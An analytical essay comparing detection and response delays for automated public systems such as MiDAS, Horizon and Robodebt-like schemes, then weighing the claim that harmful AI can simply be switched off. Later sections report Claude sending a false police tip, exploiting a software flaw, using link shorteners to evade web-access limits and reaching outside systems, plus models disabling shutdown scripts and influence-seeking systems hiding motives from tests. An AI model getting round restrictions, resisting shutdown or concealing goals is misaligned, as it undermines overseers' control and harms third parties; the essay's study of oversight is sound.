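Few employers have published audit summaries or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents from 391 employers, and they found summaries from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count. The law leaves that judgment to the employer, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has nothing to report or is hiding a tool. Wright and colleagues called this state "null compliance".

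The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the two years to June 2025.

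## How long other automated systems ran before they were caught

After the first warning about each system, the operators took five years to stop Robodebt, about six to stop the Dutch model's monthly runs, and roughly one to two to give up Amazon's tool. Five other slow failures and one very fast one are dated well enough to compare.

### Accusations that people disputed from the start

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud by unemployment claimants. The system issued fraud findings without human checks from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation. The agency had apparently lost or corrupted some records when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe, and MiDAS could not read certain scanned documents.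 MiDAS therefore accused people of hiding facts they had already reported.

One of them was Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had told the agency he had quit his job. On 29 April 2014 an administrative law judge, Winston Wheaton, threw out the fraud finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", the earliest recorded warning in the newspaper's account. In May a consultant working for the state noted that the original documents behind many transferred cases were no longer available, and in July another judge blamed MiDAS for a false accusation.

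The agency let the system run unchecked for another 15 months. By the agency's own count, MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people while it ran unchecked. If the accusations came at an even rate, nearly 14,000 of those people were accused after Wheaton's ruling. The true number may be lower, because a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, describes a spike in fraud claims as soon as the system started.

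The agency could have seen the problem in its own figures. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But as with Robodebt, the financial results looked good. The radio broadcaster Michigan Public (2015) reported that state officials were saying in August 2015 that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud. The press report in the AI Incident Database adds that a state fund made up mostly of fines from fraud claims had grown from US$3.1 million to US$155 million since 2011.

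In August 2015 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring staff to verify each fraud finding, but it kept the software. Reviewers later re-examined some of the 53,633 fraud cases and found that 93 per cent were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency later put the number of people wrongly accused because of computer errors at about 40,000 (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). About 3,000 of them shared a US$20 million settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The court gave its final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the unchecked accusations had stopped.

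The British Post Office took far longer to respond. Its Horizon software kept the accounts of about 14,000 branches, and the Post Office treated any shortfall in them as missing money that the local postmaster had stolen or had to repay. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the rollout began in about September 1999 that the software could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters started complaining of false figures almost at once, so the detection delay was close to zero, but the Post Office went on prosecuting people in England and Wales until the autumn of 2013.

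Each postmaster could see that the figures were wrong but not that others had the same trouble. The CCRC, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice, reports in *Post Office Horizon cases* that Post Office call centre staff had instructions to tell callers that no one else was having problems. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters in 2009, but national newspapers were slow to show interest, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In 2019 a judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 claimants.

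The Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people, and about 10,000 were eligible for redress in mid-2025. It has never stopped using the software, Horizon, though it introduced new versions in 2010 and 2017. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (30 June 2026) reported that the contract for a successor was still unsigned.

### Faults that the people affected could not see

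Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The city used the model between 2017 and 2021, according to the website *Rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reported that few of the people under investigation realised a model had scored them.

In 2021, the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that the model could produce biased results, for example through a variable that served as a proxy for low literacy, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations and suspended the model that year. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data from the city and found that the model discriminated by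 ethnicity and gender, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the investigation.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency was much less open. It had used machine learning to look for benefit fraud since at least 2013, according to National Technology News' *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* lists three official warnings:

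- In 2016 a government committee called the practice "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to people's privacy.
- In 2018 the agency's supervisory body concluded that the model for parental benefits did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding and questioned the analysis.
- In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

For three years from October 2021, the agency refused nearly all of the journalists' requests for information, including requests for figures it had already published in its annual reports. The journalists eventually obtained the supervisory body's data on more than 6,000 people the model had flagged in 2017. Women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education were over-represented, and the model was also more likely to flag innocent people from these groups. The official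 in charge replied that an investigation is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But people in Sweden waited for their money during the investigation, as people in the Netherlands had.

The newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings on 27 November 2024, and the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The agency told IMY on 5 September that the model had been out of use for just over a month. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) then closed the case because the processing under inquiry had ended. It did not decide whether the model had been lawful.

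In Australia a fault escaped notice even though an official took part in every decision. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail other duties. When an official recorded that a person in its final stage had no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment automatically. The law required cancellation until 8 April 2022, when parliament changed "must" to "may". Officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for that person, but the computer kept cancelling payments automatically.

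Nobody changed the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the employment department believed the amendment only described what staff already did. Services Australia, which makes the payments, had asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021, but apparently accepted the department's reassurance. Later quality checks were unlikely to find the fault because the checkers also assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

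Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had published its report two months earlier, yet the department took almost six weeks to request formal advice. It had a draft opinion by March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. On 28 November it mentioned the problem in a note published with its statistics. By then 964 people had lost their payments through decisions that did not comply with the law.

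The lawyers' advice is the better date for detection, because the department needed to know about this particular conflict with the law to fix it. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that welfare groups had warned about the framework from the start, so there was no detection delay if a general warning about automation counts.

Another error in the same framework had put people into the framework's final stage too early since July 2018. The department found it in May 2024, almost six years later, and released a fix in June. Its technical staff had found a different error in April 2020, but its checks did not reveal until July 2023 that this error was causing wrongful penalties.

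People may also never learn of a fault that denies them help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in the journal Science of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Patients the software passed over received no letter that they could dispute. The software predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015, so the fault was at least four years old when they published their findings.

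### The exam algorithm that lasted four days

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving exams, so teachers estimated their students' grades, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted these estimates with a statistical model. When students received their A-level results on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of about 700,000 teacher assessments, or about 274,000 grades, and raised only 2.2 per cent, according to AACRAO's *Almost 40% of teacher A-level assessments downgraded*.

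Before results day, the higher education think tank HEPI argued in *A-Levels 2020*, published on 10 August 2020, that the rules might make it too hard for most schools to appeal. But Ofqual did not disclose how accurate the model was until results day, as Duong complained in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, so outsiders could not debate the figures in advance.

The government first defended the system and promised students they could appeal based on their mock exams. Ofqual published guidance on these appeals and quickly withdrew it on 15 August, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. On 17 August the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades, PoliticsHome's *Downgraded A-Level and GCSE results ditched* reported.

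Ofqual later told a parliamentary committee that a different model would probably not have saved the policy, since similar ones in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had failed too.

### The delays compared

| System | Start | First recorded warning | Public exposure | Stop | People affected | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | 1 October 2013 | 29 April 2014 | By August 2015 | 7 August 2015, for unchecked accusations | About 40,000 wrongly accused | Government Technology, Michigan Public |
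| Horizon, United Kingdom | About September 1999 | Almost at once | 2009 | Autumn 2013, for prosecutions in England and Wales | About 10,000 eligible for redress | Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, CCRC |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2017 | 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | Roughly 30,000 scored | *Rotterdam risk score*, Pulitzer Center |
| Sweden's fraud model | 2013 or earlier | 2018, or 2016 on a looser reading | November 2024 | About the end of July 2025 | Hundreds of thousands scored | Lighthouse Reports, IMY |
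| Australia's jobseeker cancellations | 8 April 2022 | September 2023 | 28 November 2024 | 4 July 2024 | 964 lost payments | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| England's exam model | 13 August 2020 | 10 August 2020 at the latest | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | About 274,000 grades lowered | AACRAO, PoliticsHome |

These dates give the following delays:

| System | Detection delay | Response delay | Longer delay |
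|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 7 months | 15 months | Response |
| Horizon | Almost none | About 14 years | Response |
| Rotterdam | Up to 4 years | Less than a year | Detection |
| Sweden | 5 years or more | About 7 years | Response, on the known dates |
| Australian cancellations | About 17 months | Almost 10 months | Detection |
| English exams | None | At least a week, 4 days of it after the results | Response |

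The response delay was longer than the detection delay in four of the six cases, as it was for Robodebt and probably for Amazon. Detection took longer where the people affected could not recognise the fault. Rotterdam's welfare recipients did not see their scores, and an Australian jobseeker was unlikely to know that one word in the law had changed.

The pattern may partly reflect how closely each case has been investigated. A public inquiry with years of hearings turns up early complaints and internal doubts that nobody would otherwise have found. Each earlier warning it finds shortens the detection delay and lengthens the response delay by the same amount. Horizon has had such an inquiry and Rotterdam's model has not, so earlier warnings about Rotterdam may exist. Dating the first warning in the Swedish case to 2016 instead of 2018 has the same effect, giving a detection delay of about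 three years and a response delay of about nine.

### Why some systems stopped sooner

The English exam model harmed many people at once, whereas Australia's unlawful cancellations averaged about 36 a month nationwide, too few for any one advice centre to easily see a pattern.

Students could also compare their results with their mock exam grades and their teachers' opinion of them, and the national share of lowered grades was in the news the same morning. Postmasters who doubted Horizon's figures often had no equally authoritative record to check them against, because Horizon had replaced the branches' paper accounts.

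The students were articulate and had schools, parents and universities on their side, which probably helped. But the postmasters ran businesses and eventually had the support of members of parliament, and the prosecutions still lasted 14 years. Press attention made a clearer difference in some cases than in others. The Swedish agency ignored official criticism for years, then dropped its model about eight months after the press exposed it. The Horizon prosecutions continued for four years after Computer Weekly's 2009 article.

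The English government could also reverse its decision easily. It already held the teachers' assessments, so it could replace every calculated grade within days, and it had taken no money that it would have to return. The Post Office, by contrast, would have had to reopen hundreds of convictions. Because all these conditions were present in the only fast case, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

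### The systems that nobody has found

A list of failures includes only those that someone has discovered, so the average delay on such a list is misleading. Suppose many harmful systems all started five years ago and take ten years on average to be discovered. Suppose also that each undiscovered system has the same chance of being found every month, so the waiting times follow an exponential distribution.

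If m is the true average time to discovery and t is the time since the systems started, the share found so far is 1 − e^(−t/m). With m = 10 years and t = 5 years, that is about 39 per cent. The average time to discovery among the systems already found is m − t × e^(−t/m) ÷ (1 − e^(−t/m)), or about 2.3 years. Someone who studied only the known cases would therefore estimate the average at 2.3 years instead of ten.

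The known cases cannot correct this mistake, because their average barely changes even when the true wait is very different:

| True average wait | Share found after 5 years | Average wait among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 81% | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 30 years | 15% | 2.4 years |
| 100 years | 5% | 2.5 years |

The share found is much more informative than the average wait. If there were 1,000 such systems, investigators would have found about 393 of them after a combined wait of roughly 900 years. The other 607 would have run for five years each, about 3,035 years in total. Dividing all 3,935 years by the 393 discoveries gives the correct answer of ten years. To do this calculation, investigators need to know how many harmful systems remain undiscovered. A complete public register would show how many systems are in use, but not how many of those with no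 known harm are harmful. Auditors could estimate that by examining a random sample of the registered systems.

The same effect can create a false trend. If discovery takes ten years on average, regardless of when a system started, then among systems already found, those that started ten years ago will show an average wait of 4.2 years and those that started two years ago an average of 1.0. People would appear to be catching faults four times as fast as before.

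The public record is also biased in the opposite direction, toward long-running cases, because an operator that notices a fault in its first week and quietly repairs it rarely makes the news. Amazon's failure became known only because people who knew the project talked to a reporter, and the Australian department kept its pause quiet for almost five months. Scandals with many victims are the most likely to attract an inquiry, and a system that runs for longer can harm more people. The cases in the table are therefore poor evidence of how long a typical fault lasts, but they do show that an operator can keep a system running for years after a warning.

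A constant chance of discovery is also unrealistic. Discovery may become more likely over time as complaints accumulate and somebody notices a pattern, or less likely as people come to accept a system's decisions as normal. The numbers above depend on the assumption of a constant chance, but however the chance changes, a fault found within five years cannot have taken longer than that to find.

### What incident databases record

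*Incident 373*, the AI Incident Database's entry on MiDAS, has a description, a count of press reports and a single field for the incident date. One date is not enough to calculate a delay, and at least three matter for MiDAS: the start of unchecked accusations in October 2013, Wheaton's ruling in April 2014 and the return of human checks in August 2015.

The press reports attached to such entries contain some of this information. The report on MiDAS in the database gives the month the system started and mentions that, before the state auditor's report came out, the agency had begun requiring staff to review fraud findings. A researcher could collect such details by hand, but reporters seldom know when an operator received its first warning. For MiDAS, that date came from tribunal decisions, and the consultant's early report became public only after a freedom-of-information request.

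## Whether slow discovery weakens the claim that a harmful AI can be switched off

Robodebt, the Dutch model and Amazon's tool all ended because their operators decided to end them, which bears on a common answer to fears about advanced AI, that people would switch it off. Asked in 2016 about computers clever enough to want to destroy humanity, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice and start turning the computers off.

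### The claim and its four premises

Schmidt's answer assumes four things:

1. Someone notices that the system is doing harm.
2. That person can reach whoever is able to stop it.
3. Whoever is able to stop it wants to.
4. Stopping it ends the harm.

The claim that a harmful AI can be switched off can mean that people will stop it eventually, or that they will stop it before it does serious damage. Robodebt and the Dutch model support the first reading but count against the second. Only the second is reassuring about a system that could do irreversible damage.

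People noticed the fault early at Robodebt and Amazon, but Dutch parents noticed their debts but not the model. Harm is easier to notice than its cause, and people need to know the cause to know what to switch off. Schmidt was talking about machines trying to cause destruction, which people would presumably recognise, whereas a wrong demand from a benefits office looks much like a correct one.

The people who noticed the harm could often stop only a small part of it. Australian tribunal members, for example, could cancel only one debt at a time. Warnings that reached senior officials sometimes went no further. Amazon's delay was shorter, probably largely because its specialists worked on the tool themselves.

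Willingness was the weakest link in Australia, where the government had already counted the savings. Amazon's executives lost little by giving up.

Stopping a system prevented new harm more reliably than it ended existing harm, since the Australian agency went on collecting old debts and the Dutch office went on using old scores. Some operators cannot easily stop a system. The Post Office kept Horizon running because its branches needed it to do their accounts.

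All four conditions have to hold at once. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). In practice they tend to fail together, because an operator that gains from a system is reluctant to stop it and unpleasant to warn. The average across systems would therefore be higher than 66 per cent, but the failures would be concentrated among the systems most profitable to their operators.

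### The case for the off switch

Defenders of Schmidt's view can fairly answer that none of the three systems was out of control or resisted being switched off. Robodebt's software did arithmetic that an official could do on paper, and the Dutch model produced a number between 0 and 1. Neither could do anything outside its task. The damage was also limited, since Robodebt could reach only people with both a benefit record and a tax record, and the government later returned the money. On this view, the fault lay in slow institutions, which governments can reform without solving any problem in AI.

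Developers also watch today's AI systems much more closely than the Australian department watched its debts. The department could not even say which debts relied on averaging. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a monitoring program that looks for a model that is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

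Some AI companies have also stopped work voluntarily. Anthropic temporarily paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after its models took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI had also paused some work for safety reasons, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But these pauses concerned training and testing, and a company gives up much more when it withdraws a product that customers pay for.

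The reply refutes the claim that Robodebt is evidence that machines will resist control. It is a weaker defence of Schmidt's argument, which relied on people to notice and act, so evidence that they act slowly is a direct objection to it. Governments can reform slow institutions, but Australia's response to the Royal Commission has also been slow.

### When waiting becomes the cheaper choice

Robodebt's victims dealt with the department one at a time, and the government counted what they paid as savings. Harm that is spread across many people, suffered in private and profitable to the operator can grow until the people in charge would rather not stop it.

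Suppose a scheme harms people at a steady rate, so each month adds one unit to the eventual bill for refunds and compensation. Whoever is in charge when the scheme ends must answer for the whole bill. The present official will leave in 24 months, and each month there is a 2 per cent chance that a court or newspaper forces the scheme to end. The chance that neither does so within 24 months is 0.98 to the power of 24, or about 62 per cent, in which case the official answers for none of the bill.

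If the scheme has already run for t months, the official loses t units by stopping it now and an average of 0.38t + 4.4 units by waiting. The 0.38 is the chance that the loss falls on the official before they leave, and the 4.4 is the average amount that the extra months add.

| Months the scheme has run | Cost to the official of stopping now | Average cost to the official of waiting |
|---|---|---|
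| 3 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 24 | 24.0 | 13.7 |

After about seven months, the official loses less by waiting than by stopping the system, although waiting always harms the public more. The next official then faces the same choice with more harm to answer for. The amount of harm done each month does not change the seven-month point, because it raises the official's losses from waiting and from stopping in the same proportion.

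The figures are invented, and there is no evidence that anyone in Canberra did this calculation. Officials also have consciences, and some fear disgrace more than expense. But ordinary career incentives would be enough to cause a long delay without a conspiracy. If outside scrutiny raised the monthly chance of exposure from 2 to 10 per cent, waiting would become the cheaper choice only after more than seven and a half years.

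### Harm without a single switch

Three accounts of AI risk describe something similar on the scale of a whole society. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like" that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly, because it improves by trial and error. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. In his account, people at first notice the gap between the measure and the real goal, and they correct the measure. As the systems grow more complex, the corrections get harder, until even well-informed people disagree about whether things are going well.

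Christiano also described a second, more violent failure. Training might happen to produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Tests would remove the systems that hid this motive poorly and leave those that hid it best. A shock such as a war or a large cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures in systems that society had come to depend on.

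Robodebt resembles the first failure in one respect, because the department counted the value of the debts it claimed instead of checking whether people owed them. But the scheme used a fixed formula that was not trained to improve on that measure. The Dutch model is a closer match because it learned to predict when officials would find fault, which was only a stand-in for real error.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that Christiano's scenario did not follow from what economists know about agents who act for someone else, such as managers acting for shareholders. Economic research does not generally find that cleverer agents take much more from the people they serve. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied the next year that this research could not settle the matter either way, because its models usually assume that people can enforce a contract and seldom include someone unaware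 of what their agent can do. Hanson's point weakens the idea that losses must grow with the agent's intelligence, but the Dutch parents resembled the unaware people these models usually leave out.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. On the conventional view, a superintelligent system causes it in one decisive event. On her accumulative view, smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social problems, add up until they cross a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes the accumulative route among its pathways to disaster, in which each disruption leaves society less resilient until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It classifies this risk as unintentional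 and as involving many systems at once.

Harms add up in this way only if society repairs them more slowly than they arrive. Suppose AI systems do 10 units of damage a year, and people repair a fifth of the accumulated damage each year. The total levels off at 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. If people repair only a twentieth each year, the total climbs towards 200. Slow discovery delays repair, because nobody repairs a harm they have not found. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of repair, which appears to have been slow in the benefit scandals, with payments still under way in both countries years after the systems stopped.

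*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the most detailed version of this argument. It starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI replaced most of that labour, a government could get its tax revenue from AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

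Competition drives the process, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. Economic growth might look excellent while people's share of economic decisions shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or other basic needs. They answer the objection that people would notice and stop this by arguing that the companies gaining from it could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

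If they are right, all four of Schmidt's assumptions become weaker. Good economic figures would make it hard to agree that anything was wrong. Nobody would be in charge of the whole process, so there would be no one in particular to warn. Each company would profit from its own systems and lose customers if it withdrew them alone. If it withdrew them anyway, its rivals' systems would keep running.

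*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account. It points out that gradual accounts assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending. If most wages disappeared, many companies would lose their customers, and the people who had lost their jobs could still vote. Either could slow AI development long before people lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since competition puts whoever slows down first at a disadvantage, but countries have sometimes agreed to limit things that each had reason to continue.

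### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and one page had a tip form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip mentioned a sighting of someone who matched "the description", although the website gave no description of the killer.

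The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. This also meant the police could not have raised the alarm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October (Anthropic's own account gives 8 October). Anthropic also shut down the testing process responsible and added a check for future tests. The police called the delay unacceptable.

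The tip was one of several incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

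| | Robodebt | Dutch model | Amazon's model | Claude's false tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | None | Less than a year, or more than six | About a year from the start of work | 72 days |
| Response delay | Five years | About six years, or almost none | One to a little over two years | 11 days at most |
| Scale | About 433,000 people with debts | About 79,000 people checked | No identified victim | One tip, marked as spam |

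Anthropic was far quicker than the benefit agencies, but a 72-day delay is short only if the system does harm slowly. At Robodebt's average pace, the department would have taken about A$34 million from more than 17,000 additional people in 72 days.

Better records do not guarantee quicker discovery either. Anthropic could quote the tip word for word, so it evidently had a record all along. In a separate set of incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

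Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work, so the company had little choice but to use AI for the review. The search found no other incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip. Either the transcript containing the tip was not among the 481 million, or the search was looking for incidents more serious than a false statement on a public form.

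Outsiders have had limited means of checking such searches. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments in a report, but not incidents that the company has missed. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

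### What carries over from benefit agencies

The safest inference from the benefit scandals to advanced AI is that an off switch does nothing until someone with authority uses it. Its use will depend on managers, lawyers and ministers however capable the software becomes. The lesson that people who cannot see inside a system are poor at reporting its faults also applies to advanced AI. The Philadelphia police were no better placed than a Dutch parent to trace what had happened to its source. Unlike the benefit agencies, Anthropic looked for its own mistakes and published them, so the agencies' record is no guide to how willing a particular AI company will be to do the same.

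The scandals provide no evidence about whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off. Claude's workarounds are somewhat more relevant, since Anthropic attributes most of them to the model getting around a restriction when it should have stopped, but none of those restrictions was an attempt to shut the model down. More direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2025, in which some language models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks. Those situations were artificial, and the models could not have stopped a determined operator from shutting them down.

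The link to *Gradual Disempowerment* is also only an analogy. In that account competition pushes people out, but a benefits office has no competitors. The courts, the press and parliamentary inquiries all eventually helped correct the benefit scandals, so these cases are evidence that such institutions still work, though slowly. Dutch parents claiming childcare benefit mostly worked and paid tax, but this did not protect them. If a state's need for its citizens' work keeps it acting in their interests, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, that protection was already weak for a small group.

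Researchers could measure the delays directly if AI companies published when each incident happened, when someone first recognised it and when the company stopped it. The published records would have to include incidents that staff caught within hours, not only the late discoveries that become news.

Companies could also run drills, planting a harmless fault in a working system without telling the staff who monitor it, and timing how long they take to find it and stop the system. As with audits, a few drills would prove little, since staff who caught all of the first ten faults within a day could still be missing as many as one in four.

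Drills cannot test whether a company would stop a system that it wanted to keep. To learn this, researchers would need to study how companies respond to the first warning about a profitable product with many users, and compare companies that face strong competition with those that do not. If companies with strong rivals took longer to act on similar warnings, that would be the first direct support for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.
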